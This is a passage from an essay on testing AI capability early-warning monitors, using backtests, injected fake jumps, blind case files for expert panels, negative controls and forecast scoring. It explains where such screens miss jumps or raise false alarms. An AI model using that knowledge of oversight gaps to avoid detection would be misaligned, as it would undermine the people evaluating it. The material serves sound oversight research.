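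Jump detection needs its own test, because a forecaster could miss a jump in capabilities altogether and still have a small average error. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data available at the start of September 2024, days before the first reasoning models were released. The line would have only slightly underestimated progress over the next year.

The backtest should also count early flags separately. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026), a study of methods for detecting software slowdowns, found that many methods reported changes very early in a series, which often lowered their accuracy. If a screen raises a flag a year before a jump, it probably responded to noise, but a lenient scoring rule would count the flag as a correct warning.

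### How little six successes prove

Suppose a screen catches all six jumps in a backtest. If it really misses a share *m* of jumps, and the six are independent, its chance of catching all of them is (1 − *m*)⁶. To find the highest miss rate that is compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, the monitor looks for the value of *m* at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)⁶ = 0.05

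1 − *m* = 0.05^(1/6) = 0.607

*m* = 0.393

A screen that caught all six jumps could still be missing up to 39% of jumps overall. If it had caught five of the six, it could be missing up to 58%.

| Jumps in the test, all caught | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A monitor working with real AI data is in the top row, because Epoch AI's index shows only one clear break. Even these limits overstate how well the screen performs if several jumps had the same cause, or if the monitor used those jumps to choose the flag level.

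A monitor learns its false-alarm rate sooner because most quarters are quiet. The running example has about 19 quiet quarters in five years. If the screen raised no flags in them, the monitor could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 15%.

### Injecting artificial jumps

There have been so few real jumps in capability that testing a monitoring system requires simulated ones. Ho and colleagues tested their capability index this way. In a typical set-up, they generated 30 artificial benchmarks and 600 artificial models released over ten years, with the models' rate of progress doubling at the start of 2027. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and checked whether the index could recover the acceleration from those scores alone.

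With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when all the models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did, so a breakthrough at one company would take longer to notice. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

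The method's speed came with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Ho and colleagues conclude that the method can flag possible accelerations for further investigation but must be used with other evidence.

These false-alarm rates are much higher than the 1% invented for a slope ratio of 2 in the running example. If the 38% applied to each quarter, and the screen caught every jump, a flag would multiply the odds of a jump by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The chance of a jump would rise from 5% to 12%, which is high enough to justify a review under the earlier break-even points but far too low to justify action. At a false-alarm rate of 54%, the chance would be just under 9%, and even a review would barely be worthwhile.

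The simulation was also easier than real monitoring in some ways. It included about 60 models a year, tested on schedule, and the acceleration lasted. A new training method may instead produce a single jump in scores, as happened with o1-mini, so simulations should also include jumps of several sizes. Suppose a screen flags any new model that scores more than 4 points above the trend, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points.

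| Injected jump (index points) | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 84% |
| 8 | 98% |

A table like this is more informative than one hit rate because it shows which jumps the screen reliably catches. To build it from real data, the monitor would raise a model's capability in the index formula, calculate the benchmark scores expected at that level, add realistic errors and rerun the whole index. If most of the benchmarks are close to saturation, the index may show an injected gain of 6 points as a gain of 3.

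Simulated scores don't test the people, but physicists have found a way to do that. During a search for gravitational waves (ripples in space-time from events such as colliding stars), LIGO and its partner Virgo let a few members secretly add fake signals to the data. The analysts had agreed to the test but didn't know how many fake signals there would be, if any. The answer stayed in a sealed envelope until they had finished. They found what looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. Fairhurst writes in *The Big Dog “GW event”!* that the collaboration had already approved a paper announcing the discovery when its management revealed that the signal was fake.

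A trusted outsider could slip altered scores into a capability monitor's quarterly data in the same way. This would show whether anyone calls the panel, how long the meeting takes to arrange, and whether the panel explains away the flag. Staff couldn't safely dismiss an inconvenient flag as a test, because that quarter's data might not have been altered. The outsider would have to reveal whether the scores were altered before the monitor warned a government or delayed a release. A permanent record of the altered scores is also necessary, or a later analyst may mistake them for real ones.

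### Cases where no jump can occur

A screen that catches every injected jump may raise flags too easily. Checking for this requires negative controls, which are cases known to contain nothing that should be flagged.

Howe tested the warning signal on models that could not learn induction, the skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Ten models trained on text without any repetition, so they had nothing to learn the skill from. Five more had only one layer, which is too few for induction. The warning signal was the formation of the component that attends to the preceding word, and it gave no false alarms in these 15 runs.

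This test was weaker than it seemed, because the component had no use in text without repetition and never formed. Howe then designed an artificial language in which attending to the preceding word helped for another reason. In 10 runs on this language, the model again could not acquire induction, but the component formed and the signal gave 10 false alarms. Howe had predicted this failure and already specified a second condition, an early improvement in the model's copying at the same check. Requiring both conditions eliminated the false alarms. In 10 runs on the same language where induction did develop, the combined rule gave a median of 1,900 training steps' notice.

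The combined rule gave no false alarms in the study's 33 control runs. By the earlier calculation, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

A frontier monitor can apply the same principle with cheaper controls. It can submit an unchanged model under a new name, with new prompts and tools, and see whether the screen reports progress. It can also set a trap by training a small model on a benchmark's answers, which raises the score without much gain in ability. OpenAI's adjusted biology scores for Astra were a natural trap of this kind, since they rose mostly because of the model's refusals. A panel that dismissed a warning based on such scores for the right reason would have earned some trust.

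### Howe's blind tests

Howe also froze the warning forecasts before testing them on new cases, which is rarely done. In the 30 ordinary training runs, induction arrived a median of 975 steps after the warning. Howe used this to make a fixed forecast that induction would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the warning, a range meant to be right 90% of the time.

In the first blind test, which used a wider model and less repetitive text, all 10 arrivals fell inside the predicted interval. In the second, which used a new artificial language, 9 of 10 did. Neither test produced a false alarm, though each had only three control runs. Ten cases are too few to confirm a 90% interval precisely, since 9 out of 10 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 61%.

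Howe then looked for changes that would break the rule of a fixed interval between warning and skill, and found two. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, made the interval 2.3 times as long. Halving the number of examples the model processed at each step had about the same effect.

The warning came at a fairly constant fraction of the steps needed to reach the skill, about 84%. Howe therefore replaced the rule with a proportional one, under which a warning at step 5,000 means induction should appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule was right in all 5 runs of a third blind test, which used a learning rate Howe had not tried before. Nobody knows why the fraction is 84%, or whether it would be the same for another skill.

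Howe is explicit that the results don't show that the method works on frontier models:

- Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor, and finding one requires research into how models work internally.
- Developers train each frontier model once and have no matching runs in which the capability can't develop.
- A new training method can change the timing, so developers would have to calibrate the rule again.

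The blind tests covered one skill in two-layer models that learned artificial languages. Howe also checked seven series of public models, where the precursor generally appeared before induction. But each series has only one run per configuration, so it can't show whether the method predicts differences between runs. The experiments support the way of testing more strongly than the forecast itself. Without the trap language, the tests would have found no false alarms from the original signal.

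### When more indicators make forecasts worse

Adding more data may not fix a weak screen. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tested this on about 1.74 million records of electronic components. They tried to predict in which years the best products would improve by more than about 26% on measures such as memory speed. They compared a simple model, which used four facts about the history of each measure, with a larger one that added 20 indicators of competition between manufacturers, the range of products on sale and related matters. For each test year, they trained both models only on data from earlier years.

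Adding the 20 indicators made the model less accurate in 15 of the 19 test years and lowered its accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average. M'Hamdi and Jeong measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a year with an advance above a year without one, so guessing would score 50%. The indicators also made the model overconfident: when it gave a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed in only 10% of cases.

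The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, worsened from 0.0980 to 0.1048. Advances occurred in 262 of 2,393 cases, or 10.9%, and a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than even the simple model. Nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand, but the comparison shows how hard it is to beat a good base rate.

Components aren't AI models, and the added indicators may have been poor stand-ins for what drives progress. The data had no sales figures, for instance. Two bad years account for some of the loss in accuracy. One had only four advances, and the other was missing much of the added data. Without those two years, the average fall in accuracy was 2.4 points. A capability monitor would have far fewer cases to learn from than this study did, so there is a greater risk that added indicators would fit past noise.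 Its operators should run the screen with and without each new indicator on later data and keep only those that help.

In the study's closer look at 29 measures, the first year of an advance accounted for an average of 79% of the improvement over three years. If AI jumps are similar, a screen that detects them after they begin will usually do so after most of the gain has happened. Its useful lead time would then be the period before wide release.

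### Testing the panel

Panel members' confidence is not evidence that they are right. METR cites its own earlier research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. One remedy is to ask test questions with known answers, as Cooke's model does. For example, a developer could confidentially give the monitor unpublished benchmark results, which the panel would then try to predict.

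Blind case files test the harder skill of recognising a jump in capabilities. Each file describes a model as the monitor would have seen it at the time, with the past trend, the new scores, some transcripts and any news about training. The files should include real jumps, injected jumps and quarters without a jump. An editor must remove names and dates and alter recognisable figures, because an expert who identifies a model such as o1-mini will remember what happened next.

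Each expert sees the screen's result in a random half of the files, and other experts get the same files the other way round. The difference shows how much the screen influences the panel. Suppose that, on files where the screen gave a false alarm, experts agree with it 43% of the time when they can see its result. When they can't, they raise a flag 5% of the time. The share of cases in which they simply follow the screen is then:

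(43 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 40%

An earlier calculation used an assumed value for this figure, but the monitor can measure it using case files. These should include plenty of cases where the screen is wrong, since an expert who agrees with a correct screening result may have contributed nothing.

### Comparing the screen, the panel and both

In live use, the monitor should record three probabilities for each question: the screen's, the panel's first private estimate and the combined one. It can then compare their Brier scores:

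Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability given to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when events are rare. In the running example, a panel that gave a 0% chance of a jump every quarter would average 0.05, while one that gave the true 5% chance would average 0.0475. The first panel is useless for warning but scores almost as well. Questions about nearer, more common events show the difference faster. Examples include whether a repeat test will confirm a flag, or whether a second developer will match a new record within three months.

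Here is an invented example with four such questions, in which the combined forecast is the average of the other two:

| Question | Outcome | Screen | Panel | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 2 | No | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | No | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Brier score | | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.136 |

The combination wins, but part of its advantage is guaranteed. Under squared-error scoring, the average of two forecasts can never score worse than the average of their two scores, which is 0.148 here. The combined system should therefore be credited with adding something only if it beats the better of its two parts.

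Four questions are too few to show that one method scores better than another on average. If the scores of two methods typically differ by 0.1 on a single question, and the true average difference is 0.01, the monitor needs about 400 questions before the average difference is twice its standard error. At 20 questions a quarter, that takes five years.

The comparison should also include very simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament beat neither the trend nor a rule that predicted no change. There was weak evidence that the group's median forecast beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. The institute attributes these results partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A panel has its best chance of beating the trend when a quantity jumps, which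 is when the simple rules fail.

Live results on jumps will arrive too slowly to show whether the panel helps catch them. In the running example, the screen alone catches 80% of jumps, and the screen and panel together catch 94% if either can raise a flag. The chance of catching six jumps out of six is 26% for the screen and 69% for the pair, so a perfect record would be only 2.6 times as likely with the panel. For many years, most of the evidence will have to come from case files and injections.

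Live scoring is still worth starting at once because no other test completely rules out hindsight. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports the results for four models of currency crises that IMF staff had tracked since 1999. One model with a long forecasting horizon did better than guesswork, rating agencies and private analysts. Results for the other long-horizon model were inconclusive, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally performed poorly. Only one of the four clearly performed well, even though financial crises provide far more history to learn from than AI does.

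### Why tail probabilities can't be scored directly

Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.01%. Ten years without a catastrophe would refute neither estimate, because that outcome has a probability of 99% under the first and 99.9% under the second. It would take about 3,300 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

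A panel that forecasts the size of the damage faces a further problem that more data can't solve. Statisticians normally use "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no such rule can reliably separate forecasts by how they treat extremes. For example, a forecast of losses from cyberattacks might treat enormous losses as extremely rare. Replacing one-thousandth of it with a forecast in which they are much more common produces a far more dangerous tail, but hardly changes the expected score because the new forecast is otherwise nearly the same as the original. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) notes that this weakness affects the continuous ranked probability score, arguably the most popular score for numerical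 forecasts.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy. In the running example, a monitor that raised a flag every quarter would look perfect to anyone who examined only the quarters with jumps. A fair evaluation has to include the quiet quarters and use the weight on misses that the monitor chose beforehand.

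Monitors can test some of the steps that lead to a tail estimate. In the earlier example of a biological attack, a randomised trial like the one Parry and colleagues studied can check the panel's view of the laboratory stage, and can show that one factor in the estimate was several times too high. The final probability remains a judgement, because nobody can test the later steps by experiment.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

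A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Suppose a panel correctly says, in 50 separate cases, that a model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm within a year if nobody acts. Developers then add safeguards that reduce the chance to 2%. Harm will follow in about one case instead of ten, and the panel will seem to have exaggerated the danger tenfold. *Forecaster's Dilemma* cites earlier work on the same difficulty in business, where a forecast can influence which products a company develops or advertises.

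The panel can reduce the confusion by giving two probabilities, one for the case in which developers add safeguards and one for the case in which they don't. The monitor later scores only the forecast whose condition came true. This is fairer, but the test is still biased because developers will add safeguards mainly where the panel is most worried. The cases without safeguards will be those that looked safest from the start, so the monitor will rarely be able to score the panel's most alarming forecasts.

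A monitor could get better evidence by making some small decisions at random. For example, it could randomly choose which models with weak flags get extra testing immediately and which get the same tests three months later, then compare the results. Monitors should not randomize safeguards against a catastrophe.

This problem affects forecasts about capabilities less than forecasts about harm, because withholding a model doesn't change what it can do in a test. But if a developer pauses training in response to a warning, the predicted jump may arrive late or not at all.
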